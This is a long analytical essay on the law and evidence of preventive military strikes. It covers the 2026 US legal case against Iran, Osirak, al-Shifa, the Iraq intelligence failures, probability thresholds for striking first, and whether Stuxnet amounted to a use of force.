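Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, answered the critics on 21 April in a statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He said the United States did not rely on imminence. In his view, it was resuming a conflict that had existed since at least June 2025 and probably for years before.

Rubinstein starts from Iran's record, citing well over a hundred attacks on American personnel in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024 by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the groups they support. He says the United States has established that Iran directed and controlled some of these groups' operations, which partly answers Finucane's point about responsibility.

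He then argues that the June ceasefire only paused the conflict. He applies a test from the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which a war is over only when military operations have ended with enough stability that fighting is unlikely to resume. Iran, Israel and the United States all kept planning for another round. He concludes that the United States did not need to show again that an attack was imminent, or that force was necessary and proportionate. He cites Brian Egan's 2016 statement that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess imminence before each strike, and asserts that the same principle applies to fighting another state.

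The weakest step is using the Red Cross test. Lawyers use it to decide how long the rules of war continue to protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians, and they have good reason to end that protection late. If the same test decided when a state may resume bombing, any tense ceasefire would permit an attack. The same theory would equally have allowed Iran to strike first in February. Egan's principle also assumes that the first use of force was lawful, so any doubt about the legality of force in 2025 also weakens the case for 2026. Rubinstein says that no party declared an end to hostilities, which is hard to reconcile with the defence secretary's announcement.

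Although the United States disclaimed any reliance on imminence, its lawyer's statement offers a very broad version of it as a fallback in case these arguments fail. Rubinstein writes in a footnote that the "last effective opportunity" to protect people from an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran had a weapon. This is the last-window test without the short time limit that its supporters usually require. Another footnote cites Bethlehem's principles on imminence.

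In a reply for Just Security, Finucane called the claim of an ongoing conflict a "red herring". Lewis and Zengerle, reporting for Reuters, quote his warning that such a permissive justification could further erode the limits on force. Dorf on Law's *Trump's War Against Iran Violates International Law* (2026) argues that Iranian attacks on American and Israeli targets had declined since June. If so, past attacks had become a worse guide to what Iran was about to do.

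Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was still contesting the American case in November. EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026) summarises an article in which he argued that a forecast of future danger does not meet the conditions of Article 51, and that the Security Council had not authorised the strikes. His side is easier to argue because the state that uses force has to justify it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. But the American case never rested only on a forecast, so he would also need to answer the claims about Iran's earlier attacks.

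More outsiders objected openly than in 2025. The UN Secretary-General condemned the strikes on the day they began. Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid taking part in what they considered an illegal war. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, went further and said that international law does not permit anticipatory self-defence at all. In a letter published in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* collection, more than a hundred international lawyers warned that the American strikes violated the Charter, though no court has ruled on the war.

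### Did bombing Osirak delay an Iraqi bomb?

Supporters of the Osirak raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, later thanked the commander of the Israeli air force for making his job easier.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on Iraqi sources and judges the raid less favourably. She argues that Iraq had explored the possibility of a bomb before the raid but had no organised programme to build one. Afterwards Saddam Hussein ordered a secret one. Because the reactor was gone, his scientists had to enrich uranium, which was slower and technically harder than producing plutonium. The programme was badly run, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a weapon. The programme ended only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War and intrusive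 inspections.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, claimed that after the raid the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and its budget from $400 million to $10 billion. Former colleagues have accused him of exaggerating, so the figures may be too high, but the programme certainly grew.

Both sides can be partly right, because the raid closed one route to a bomb but also gave Saddam a reason to take another that the IAEA was not watching. The dispute is about what he would have done without the raid. If he already meant to build a bomb once the reactor was running, the raid delayed him, but if he was undecided, it may have persuaded him to build one. Iraq later hid its enrichment work from inspectors, which supports Israel's distrust of them but doesn't show that they were missing anything in 1981.

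The Syrian raid was more successful. Syria had depended on North Korea for the reactor and is not known to have built another. In 2014 Islamic State captured much of the surrounding region, and Israeli officials have since asked what would have happened if the reactor had still been there. But Syria soon fell into civil war, which would probably have disrupted the programme anyway.

### What studies of many attacks have found

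Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied when states attacked nuclear programmes, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign policies differed widely. These findings fit Levy's expectation that leaders care about a rival's hostility as well as its growing strength.

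It is difficult to measure whether attacks on weapons programmes work, because a state with violent enemies has more reason to want a bomb. If bombed programmes are unusually persistent, the bombing may have made the government more determined, or the attacker may have picked a government that was already determined. Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded in *Attacking the Atom* (2011) that strikes can delay a programme, but only under limited conditions.

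The cases of Iraq and Syria suggest some of those conditions. Each country had one large, expensive building that it could not easily replace without foreign help. Iran had several sites, its own centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and thousands of people who knew how to build and run them. An air raid can wreck the machines and kill some of the experts, but the surviving experts will still have their knowledge.

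### How far did the strikes set Iran back?

American estimates of how far the June 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme varied widely. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at only a few months. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon soon estimated a delay of one to two years. The estimates may have differed partly because they measured different things. Replacing an industrial enrichment plant could take years, while a government that had hidden some uranium and a few hundred centrifuges might need much less time to make a single bomb.

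Nobody outside Iran can settle the matter, because the inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), published on 13 November, says the June campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. Iran declared that plant to the IAEA in 2025 but has never let inspectors in. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, how many centrifuges Iran has left or whether enrichment has stopped.

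The IAEA cannot account for the 440 kilograms either. In November it reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons work. Its inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

A ceasefire began on 8 April 2026, but in mid-November the IAEA was still urging small steps that might lead to a wider agreement. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and demanded that it let the inspectors return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). They also warned that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was still unverified, about seventeen months after the first bombs fell (Israel National News, 2026, *Iran's enriched uranium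 raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

The strikes have almost certainly made it harder for Iran to produce enriched uranium in quantity. They have also left other governments knowing much less about what Iran already has. Before June 2025 the IAEA could estimate the stockpile to within a few kilograms. Governments now have less evidence for judging whether Iran is close to a bomb than Israel had when it attacked, and that uncertainty may become an argument for attacking again.

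### Has muted protest changed the rule?

The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid but has condemned none of the later attacks. The attackers' own claims suggest that states do not accept preventive strikes on nuclear programmes, although some lawyers might infer acceptance from the lack of later condemnations.

| Attack | Did the attacker say that time was running out? | Did it cite a conflict already under way? |
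|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Yes, because the reactor was about to start | Partly, by citing Iraq's declared state of war |
| Syria, 2007 | It gave no public reasons at the time | No |
| Iran, June 2025 | Yes, Israel did | Yes |
| Iran, 2026 | Yes, but the United States made this a secondary argument | Yes, as the main argument |

Israel's 2007 raid on Syria is poor evidence of a new customary rule. Israel claimed no legal right to carry it out, so other governments had no claim to accept or reject. Their silence does not meet either of the International Law Commission's conditions for treating silence as acceptance very well, since most governments did not know for months what Israel had bombed and Syria was not asking for their support.

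The G7's 2025 statement is better evidence of a change, because it came from several important governments. But they affirmed a right of self-defence that nobody disputes, and did not say that a state may bomb a programme years before it produces a weapon. The BRICS countries, which represent far more people, took the opposite view. In 2026 even some close allies of the United States refused to help.

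The United States has also avoided claiming a general right of prevention, and Finucane says it has never adopted one as its legal position. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice said that when a state breaks a rule but defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within the rule, it confirms the rule instead of weakening it. By arguing that it was already at war with Iran, the United States accepted that it needed such an exception.

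The law on preventive strikes is therefore much as it was in 1981, though a powerful state now faces weaker consequences for breaking it. The argument about existing conflicts is a more serious threat to the rule. If enough governments accepted it, a state in a long and violent dispute could attack its enemy's laboratories whenever it chose, without showing that any attack was imminent. The argument would not justify such a strike on a rival the state had never fought.

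## How sure must a state be before it strikes first?

The International Court of Justice expects a state that claims self-defence to prove its case, but neither the Court nor governments have settled how strong the proof must be. Governments have sometimes acted on poor evidence. In 1998 the United States destroyed a factory in Sudan that it believed was making an ingredient of nerve gas, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq largely to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had.

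### Why the evidence gets weaker with distance

Betts thinks preemption is more legitimate than prevention only because the evidence for it is usually better. In *Striking First* he treats an enemy's mobilisation for an attack as the start of the war. Other governments can often see a mobilisation, though they may mistake a precautionary one for preparation to attack. A government planning a preventive war has to predict what its enemy will do years later, and Betts thinks it can almost never do so confidently enough to justify the certain harm of fighting.

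A distant attack is hard to predict partly because several things must happen first. Suppose a neighbour's factory has a 90 per cent chance of producing bombers on time, the neighbour has a 50 per cent chance of still being hostile by then, and a hostile neighbour with bombers has a 30 per cent chance of attacking. The chance of an attack is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 14 per cent. For a government that sees fuelled bombers and has a copy of their orders, the main uncertainty is whether the orders are genuine.

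Betts gives two examples from the Cold War, and in both the situation later changed in a way that no spy could have reported in advance. In the early 1950s Francis Matthews, the US navy secretary, and several others called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but Stalin was dead by 1953. In the 1960s American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities, and within a decade President Nixon had turned China into a tacit ally.

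Dipert also treats imminence as a rule of thumb for whether a government knows enough to strike. Waiting usually gives a government more information and time to correct its mistakes, so he wants stronger evidence the further off the attack is. If a state knew that an attack would come in two years and that delay would lead to more deaths, he would let it strike now. In real cases, he requires evidence that makes the threat "all but certain", and he requires the government to check how often the same kind of source has been right.

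Dipert expects technology to make such certainty more common. Governments once went to war over hand-carried letters that reported distant attacks and could have been forged. He argues that satellites and intercepted messages may give a modern government better evidence of a future attack than those letters gave of a past one. But satellites mostly show what a rival has built, and the case for preventive war also depends on what the rival intends. Philosophers who think a state must do something wrong before it becomes a legitimate target would object to a preventive strike even if the forecast were certain.

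### The factory in Khartoum

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing hundreds of people. Thirteen days later the United States fired missiles at a training camp in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa factory in Khartoum. According to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), President Clinton told Congress that the strikes were a response to an "imminent threat of further terrorist attacks", and told the public that the factory was producing an essential ingredient of nerve gas and had links to Osama bin Laden's network.

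The United States had good evidence of bin Laden's intentions, since he had just attacked it twice, but its evidence against the factory was much weaker. A CIA operative had collected soil near the site, and a laboratory had found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. According to OODA Loop (2004), Clinton ordered the strike after officials working for his counter-terrorism chief, Richard Clarke, concluded that bin Laden had access to VX. The State Department's intelligence analysts had strong doubts.

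Even if the laboratory was right about the soil, the sample could not show three things that also had to be true: that the EMPTA came from the factory, that someone was turning it into VX, and that bin Laden could get the VX.

Chemists soon questioned the sample. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) describes tests that the factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned from European laboratories. When chemists added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, they recovered less than 2 per cent of it after five days, whereas the American sample had reportedly gone a month before analysis. EMPTA breaks down into EMPA, which probably lasts for years. British scientists had found a similar residue of the nerve agent sarin in an Iraqi village four years after a chemical attack. The laboratories found neither EMPTA nor EMPA in samples from the factory.

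Idris stood to gain from these results, and clean samples cannot prove that nobody ever handled EMPTA there. But American officials did not release enough detail about their own test for other chemists to check it.

The evidence of a link to bin Laden was no stronger. The owners alleged in their complaint, which the D.C. Circuit had to take as true at that stage, that the United States did not know whose factory it was attacking. Officials learned Idris's name within three days and began telling reporters that he had ties to bin Laden. The owners also said the factory made over half the medicines used in Sudan. The strike killed one employee and wounded eleven, according to ZNetwork's *The 25th Anniversary of a Shameful Act of US State Terrorism*.

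Testimony from Jamal al-Fadl, a defector from al-Qaeda, later gave Clinton's defenders some support. The New York Review of Books called it partial but striking corroboration that al-Qaeda had been involved in producing chemical weapons in Khartoum. His testimony makes the fear of a chemical attack more reasonable, but a raid on one building needs evidence about that building. In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books (2002), defenders of the strike still called the judgement correct and spoke of preempting a "possible attack". Gentili had also allowed rulers to act on dangers that were only possible.

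Sudan unsuccessfully asked the Security Council to investigate. Sudan also circulated a study by the American researcher Michael Barletta with its *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (United Nations, 1998). Barletta thought the factory had probably played no part in making chemical weapons.

### The search for Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies gave Congress a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons, having taken about three weeks to write it. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if nobody stopped it, would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade.

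After the invasion, the United States and its allies sent the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. The group reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme by the mid-1990s. Saddam Hussein hoped to restart some of this work once UN sanctions ended, but the group found no formal plan to do so.

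President Bush had meanwhile appointed a commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. It reported on 31 March 2005. Belfer Center's *Iraq WMD Commission* (2005) quotes the commission's conclusion that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

The agencies had reasonably assumed that Iraq was still pursuing weapons, since it had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991 and obstructed inspectors until they left in 1998. As RFE/RL (2005) reports, analysts interpreted what little evidence they had in light of that assumption. When they failed to find a weapon, they could conclude that Iraq had hidden it well, and by that reasoning no search could have cleared Iraq.

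Much of the biological case rested on one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed his reports on without checking whether he was reliable. Some officials had begun to doubt him by late 2002, but Secretary of State Colin Powell still used his claims at the Security Council in February 2003. Curveball had made them up, and he would have failed Dipert's check on sources.

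For the chemical case, analysts relied heavily on satellite photographs of tanker trucks at suspected depots. They thought the trucks were there to clean up chemical spills and that activity at the depots had increased in 2002. But the satellites had started photographing the depots more often, so analysts were bound to see more trucks.

The nuclear case depended a good deal on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for rockets, and they were right. The State Department's analysts did not accept that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme. The CIA left most of this disagreement out of the version it published.

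Even accurate claims about the weapons would not have shown that an attack was coming. The agencies thought Saddam was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being, because such attacks would strengthen the American case for war. They also admitted having little confidence in their judgment of when he would use the weapons. The evidence also changed before the invasion. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

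The Silberman–Robb commission found no indication that the agencies had distorted the evidence. But it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence", according to a statement quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard. If it had, better analysis would have solved only part of the problem. The commission also found, according to the Arms Control Association, that American intelligence on the weapons programmes of North Korea and Iran was not much better than its intelligence on Iraq.

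A reasonable belief can be wrong. Dipert thinks it was highly rational to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, though he doubts that these weapons alone posed a grave enough threat to justify war. He thinks the evidence of biological and nuclear weapons almost certainly fell short of his threshold.

Dipert also suggests that a government test its evidence before it acts by trying to persuade friendly states that have their own intelligence services. If it cannot, the evidence is probably too weak. He thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough to pass this test in 2003, despite opposition from France, Germany and others. The test works only if the allies have separate evidence, because several governments that had all relied on Curveball would still have had only one witness.

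### What a court would ask for

The International Court came closest to setting a standard in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, and in April 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms after each incident.

The Court held that the United States had to prove that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it. The judges found the evidence about the missile insufficient. They called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", although the US Navy had found other mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers. They also held that the test of necessity was strict and objective and left a government no "measure of discretion". (Iran lost its own claim for compensation on other grounds.)

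The judges did not say what evidence would have been enough, and one of them, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised the omission. The incidents had already happened and left physical traces, whereas a state that predicts an attack will seldom have evidence that solid.

Some lawyers would require "clear and convincing" evidence. Mary Ellen O'Connell argued for this standard in 2002, after the United States went to war in Afghanistan, and Green has since urged the Court to adopt it. It requires more than a probable claim but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts do not attach a number to it, though it is often equated roughly with a probability of 75 per cent. The standard seems a sensible compromise. In a genocide case in 2007 the Court asked for "fully conclusive" evidence, which a threatened state could hardly ever obtain in time. A balance of probabilities, on the other hand, would let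 a state strike when the threat was only slightly more likely than not to be real.

Courts seldom get to apply any standard to a first strike. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. In the al-Shifa case, the D.C. Circuit refused to review the decision to attack because it considered the wisdom of such decisions a matter for the President and Congress. Betts also puts the burden of proof on those who want to strike first, but as a matter of prudence. He argues that starting a war brings certain losses to prevent an attack that may never come. Officials can apply his standard before they launch a strike, when it could still prevent a mistake.

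### Working out the odds

Suppose a government suspects many states of secretly building a dangerous weapon, and 10 per cent of them are doing so. Its intelligence service flags 80 per cent of the states that are arming, but also 10 per cent of those that are not. Of every 1,000 suspects, it therefore flags 80 of the 100 that are arming and 90 of the 900 that are not. The probability that a flagged state is arming is 80/170, or about 47 per cent, though someone who knew only that the service catches 80 per cent of arming states might have guessed 80 per cent.

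Now suppose a strike costs 30, succeeds 60 per cent of the time and, if the target really is arming, averts a harm of 100. If *p* is the probability that the target is arming, the strike is worth its cost only if

*p* × 0.6 × 100 > 30,

which means that *p* must be above 0.5. At 0.47, the government should hold back.

The answer depends heavily on how many suspects were arming to begin with.

| Share of suspects arming | Probability that a flagged state is arming | Probability that an unflagged state is arming | Strike a flagged state? |
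|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.01 | No |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.02 | No |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.05 | Yes |

A second source that is equally accurate and fully independent would flag 64 of the 80 arming states again, but only 9 of the 90 innocent ones. The probability that a state flagged by both sources is arming would then be 64/73, or 0.88. If the second source merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.47.

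The example also makes striking look better than it often is, because it assumes that every state that is arming will attack. If only one in four would, the average harm averted falls to 25, and a strike that costs 30 isn't worth it even if the government is certain that the target is arming. A mistaken strike may also cost more than a correct one, because the victim may respond by building the weapon. If hitting an innocent state costs 60 instead of 30, *p* must be above 0.67.

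Dipert tried to find a threshold with computer simulations in which two players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. Some strategies that included preventive attacks reduced total destruction, but destruction rose once much more than 10 per cent of those attacks were mistaken. He therefore suggests that a state should be about 90 per cent accurate. In the example above, a government that struck every flagged state would be wrong 53 per cent of the time. Dipert admits that his figure depends heavily on the values he chose, so it should not be taken as a rule for real wars.

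### Acting on a one per cent chance

Huntsman (2018), in *Just Strike*, cites the journalist Ron Suskind's account of how Vice President Dick Cheney reacted to reports that Pakistanis might be helping al-Qaeda build a weapon of mass destruction. Cheney believed that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of this, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind called this the "one percent doctrine".

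The best argument for striking when an attack is unlikely is the size of the possible loss. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said of Iraq that she did not want "the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". Vattel had similarly argued that a ruler could accept weaker proof of a greater danger. In the example, a 1 per cent chance would justify the strike if the harm were more than 5,000 instead of 100. A nuclear explosion in a large city could well be that much worse than a limited raid.

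But this does not justify treating a 1 per cent chance of attack as a certainty. If the attack would do 5,000 units of harm and a strike has a 60 per cent chance of preventing it, the strike averts an expected loss of 30 units. A government that treated the attack as certain would put that figure at 3,000, and could start a war that does up to a hundred times as much harm as the strike can be expected to avert.

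The doctrine also makes intelligence nearly useless. Every unflagged state in the table has a probability of arming above 1 per cent, so a government that struck at that level would attack even the suspects its intelligence service had not flagged. War also carries small risks of catastrophe, such as escalation or the loss of control over an enemy's weapons, and a leader who takes every 1 per cent chance seriously should count those risks too.

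Measures short of an attack make more sense at such low odds. In the Pakistani case, for example, the United States pressed Pakistan to detain and question the scientists it was worried about.

### When suspicion itself leads to war

Careful governments can still go to war by mistake. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model a state that can arm in secret and a stronger state that may attack to stop it. In Fearon's work, the commitment problem arises when a rival's power is going to grow, but in this model the rival decides whether to increase its power.

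If the stronger state could see everything its rival did, the most important cases would not lead to war. The stronger state would threaten to attack as soon as the rival began to build a weapon dangerous enough to be worth fighting over. The rival would know that it could not finish the weapon in time, so it would not start building it.

The threat of attack deters a rival less well if the stronger state may miss signs that the rival is arming. If the stronger state attacked only when it had proof, the rival might arm in secret and reveal the weapon once it was too late to stop. If it always attacked on suspicion, arming would waste the rival's money, so the rival would not arm and the attacks would be pointless. Neither pattern can last, so the rival sometimes arms and the stronger state sometimes attacks without proof. Some of its attacks therefore hit a rival that is not arming.

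Debs and Monteiro find that these mistakes become more likely when preventive attacks are more effective. The break-even calculation above suggests why. If a strike works 90 per cent of the time instead of 60, the probability needed to justify it falls from 0.5 to 0.33. A government that attacks at the break-even point will then be wrong two times in three instead of one in two. Debs and Monteiro use their argument to explain the invasion of Iraq. The United States expected to win quickly and with few losses, so it was willing to fight on ambiguous evidence.

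A state without banned weapons may still have reason to resist inspections. Saddam Hussein cooperated only grudgingly, and the Iraq Survey Group found that he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Proving to Washington that he had none would also have shown Tehran that Iraq was weak. By 2002 he could not easily have proved it anyway, because Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and had kept poor records.

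Refusing inspection is weaker evidence that a state is arming than it looks, because other states also refuse, to protect military secrets or keep an enemy guessing. Suppose that 10 per cent of suspects are arming, and that 90 per cent of those refuse inspectors, as do 60 per cent of the rest. A refusal then raises the probability that a suspect is arming only from 10 to 14 per cent. Outsiders learn more when a state admits inspectors, at least where there are reactors and centrifuges to count. Inspectors may learn much less about a project that consists mostly of software, such as a rival's AI programme.

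## Was the Stuxnet sabotage an unlawful use of force?

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers found in 2010, probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. If it did, it was a use of force according to most published legal opinion, and none of the usual legal justifications fits it well. No court has considered the case, because no government has admitted making Stuxnet and Iran never sued anyone over it.

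### What happened at Natanz

Natanz enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in fast, fragile centrifuges. Stuxnet reached the plant's control systems even though they had no internet connection. It made the centrifuges run in ways that could wreck them while the operators saw normal readings. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a technical study of the code, describes an earlier version that raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and a simpler, later one that changed their speed.

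In June 2012 the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had made Stuxnet as part of a campaign that began under President George W. Bush and continued under President Obama. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, gives the campaign's reported code name as Olympic Games. The newspaper relied mainly on unnamed officials, and neither government has formally accepted responsibility.

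The usual estimate is that Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz to Stuxnet. It comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a December 2010 paper by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. The paper compared the code with inspectors' records of machines that Iran had removed. It concluded that the attack failed if the goal was to destroy every centrifuge in the plant, but may have succeeded for a while if the goal was to break a limited number without being noticed.

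Iran has never confirmed that figure. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in 2010 that hostile software had affected some centrifuges, though he did not name Stuxnet. CCDCOE's *Stuxnet*, a legal analysis from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, points out that the centrifuges were an old model that had been breaking down for years. Some of the machines Iran removed might have failed anyway.

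### How much time did it gain?

According to the New York Times, Obama administration officials estimated that the campaign had set Iran back by eighteen months to two years. The lost machines alone can hardly account for that. If Iran would otherwise have been running all 9,000 centrifuges, losing 1,000 of them for a year would have cut that year's output by a ninth, or about six weeks' worth. The official estimate must include other delays, such as the time engineers spent looking for faults or any expansion they put off.

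The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, thinks Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) finds the evidence of damage circumstantial and argues that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, her reasons are that Iran learned to protect its plants better and that other governments relaxed because they thought the programme had suffered a major setback.

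Sceptics also cite Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, which the Cato Institute says grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. But a stock grows as long as any centrifuges are running, so the increase does not show how much Iran would have had without the sabotage. Barzashka concedes that the stock might have grown faster without it. A delay of some months seems plausible, but the public evidence cannot establish a two-year delay.

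### A preventive aim

Van Dine (2016) describes Stuxnet's goal as slowing or halting Iran's enrichment of uranium. Iran had no bomb, and in 2007 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that it had stopped designing one in 2003. It enriched uranium to no more than about 5 per cent until February 2010, when it began producing some at about 20 per cent, still far below weapons grade. There is no public evidence that Iran was about to attack the United States or Israel while the malware was operating.

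The attackers were therefore trying to prevent a danger that might arise years later. Levy would not call a covert operation a preventive war, but the motive is the same. American officials reportedly also hoped that sabotage would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. This is a serious argument for the sabotage, because malware that breaks machines is much less likely to kill people than an air raid.

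Langner suspects that the aim later changed. He argues that between 2008 and 2009 the makers realised they were running the first field experiment with a weapon of this kind, and became less careful about secrecy. He infers this from the code, which is weak evidence of what officials were thinking. If he is right, part of the operation would be even harder to justify, because testing a weapon on another country's plant is not self-defence.

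### Did it amount to force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice said that the ban applies whatever the weapon. Lawyers therefore use the scale-and-effects test, under which a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. The phrase comes from the Court's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, which used it to distinguish armed attacks from minor border incidents.

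The best-known statement of the test is in the Tallinn Manual, a book of rules that legal experts wrote for the centre in Tallinn. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, the project began in 2009, after cyber attacks on Estonia and Georgia, under the direction of Michael Schmitt, who had proposed the last-window test. The first edition appeared in 2013 and the second in 2017. The experts wrote as individuals, so the manual does not bind any state.

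In 1999 Schmitt proposed a list of factors for judging whether other states would see a cyber operation as force, and the manual contains an expanded version. The table applies the expanded version to Stuxnet, assuming that the press reports and the damage estimate are right.

| Factor | Question | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm did it do? | About 1,000 broken machines, nobody reported hurt |
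| Immediacy | How quickly did the harm follow? | Slowly, over months |
| Directness | Did the operation itself cause the harm? | Yes, by changing how the machines ran |
| Invasiveness | How well protected was the target? | Very well, since it was a guarded plant cut off from the internet |
| Measurability | Can anyone count the harm? | Only roughly |
| Military character | Were armed forces involved? | Reportedly, alongside intelligence agencies |
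| State involvement | Was a state behind it? | Reportedly two |
| Presumptive legality | Does the law usually allow acts of this type, as with propaganda? | No |

The list doesn't assign weights to its factors, but severity counts most. SecurityWeek quotes the experts as agreeing that any cyber operation that harmed people or damaged objects was, at a minimum, a use of force. By that standard, breaking the centrifuges would be enough to make Stuxnet a use of force, and the other factors would matter mainly for operations that break nothing. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force.

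The lack of proof that Stuxnet broke anything only partly weakens this conclusion, because several governments also count harm that the attacker could expect. In its 2020 position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, Israel said that a cyber operation can be a use of force if it "is expected to cause physical damage, injury, or death", provided that causing the same result by physical means would also be a use of force. Code written to break centrifuges meets the expected-damage part of that test even if some of them survived.

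It is harder to say whether the same damage done by conventional means would be a use of force. Suppose two agents had secretly entered Natanz and smashed 1,000 centrifuges with hammers. An invading army that did the same would plainly have used force, but states often treat small acts of secret sabotage as crimes or violations of sovereignty. The scale-and-effects test compares malware with conventional operations, so it cannot give a clear answer where the law on conventional sabotage is unclear. The Tallinn Manual avoids this difficulty by treating damage to objects as sufficient.

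### What governments have said

Most governments that have published a position agree with the experts about physical damage. In 2012 the United States said that cyber activities causing death, injury or "significant destruction" would probably count as force, giving a nuclear meltdown as one example. Its lawyers could argue that the loss of 1,000 centrifuges does not reach that level, though in 2020 the Defense Department used a simpler test, which was whether the damage would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it. In 2026 Slovenia said that operations causing physical damage or injury would ordinarily be a use of force and that minor disruption alone would not. It treats the deliberate targeting of critical infrastructure as a further sign that an operation is a use of force.

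Governments disagree more about operations that cause no physical damage. CCDCOE records that France, the Netherlands and Norway accept that these can be a use of force, and Norway includes severe disruption of a banking system. Italy calls the question controversial, and Israel said only that there might be room to examine it further. If someone had erased the control software at Natanz without harming a centrifuge, these governments might well disagree about whether that was a use of force.

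The published consensus covers only some states. Digital Watch reports that the chair of a UN working group counted 32 countries and two regional groups with positions on how international law applies to cyberspace. Thailand and South Korea published theirs in July 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises an early 2026 survey of the alliance, which found that 17 of its 32 members had published their own positions and ten more were covered only by a 2024 European Union declaration. Russia, China, Cuba and Pakistan want new legal instruments, and many other states have not stated a detailed position.

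### Was it an armed attack?

The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was grave enough to be an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right of self-defence. The loss of one centrifuge in nine at a plant Iran considered vital is more serious than a minor border clash. But nobody is known to have died, no release of dangerous material was reported, and Iran could replace the machines. France has said that a use of force may fall short of an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible. *The Degrees of Force Exercised in the Cyber Battlespace* likewise treats the operation as a use of force but not an act of armed conflict.

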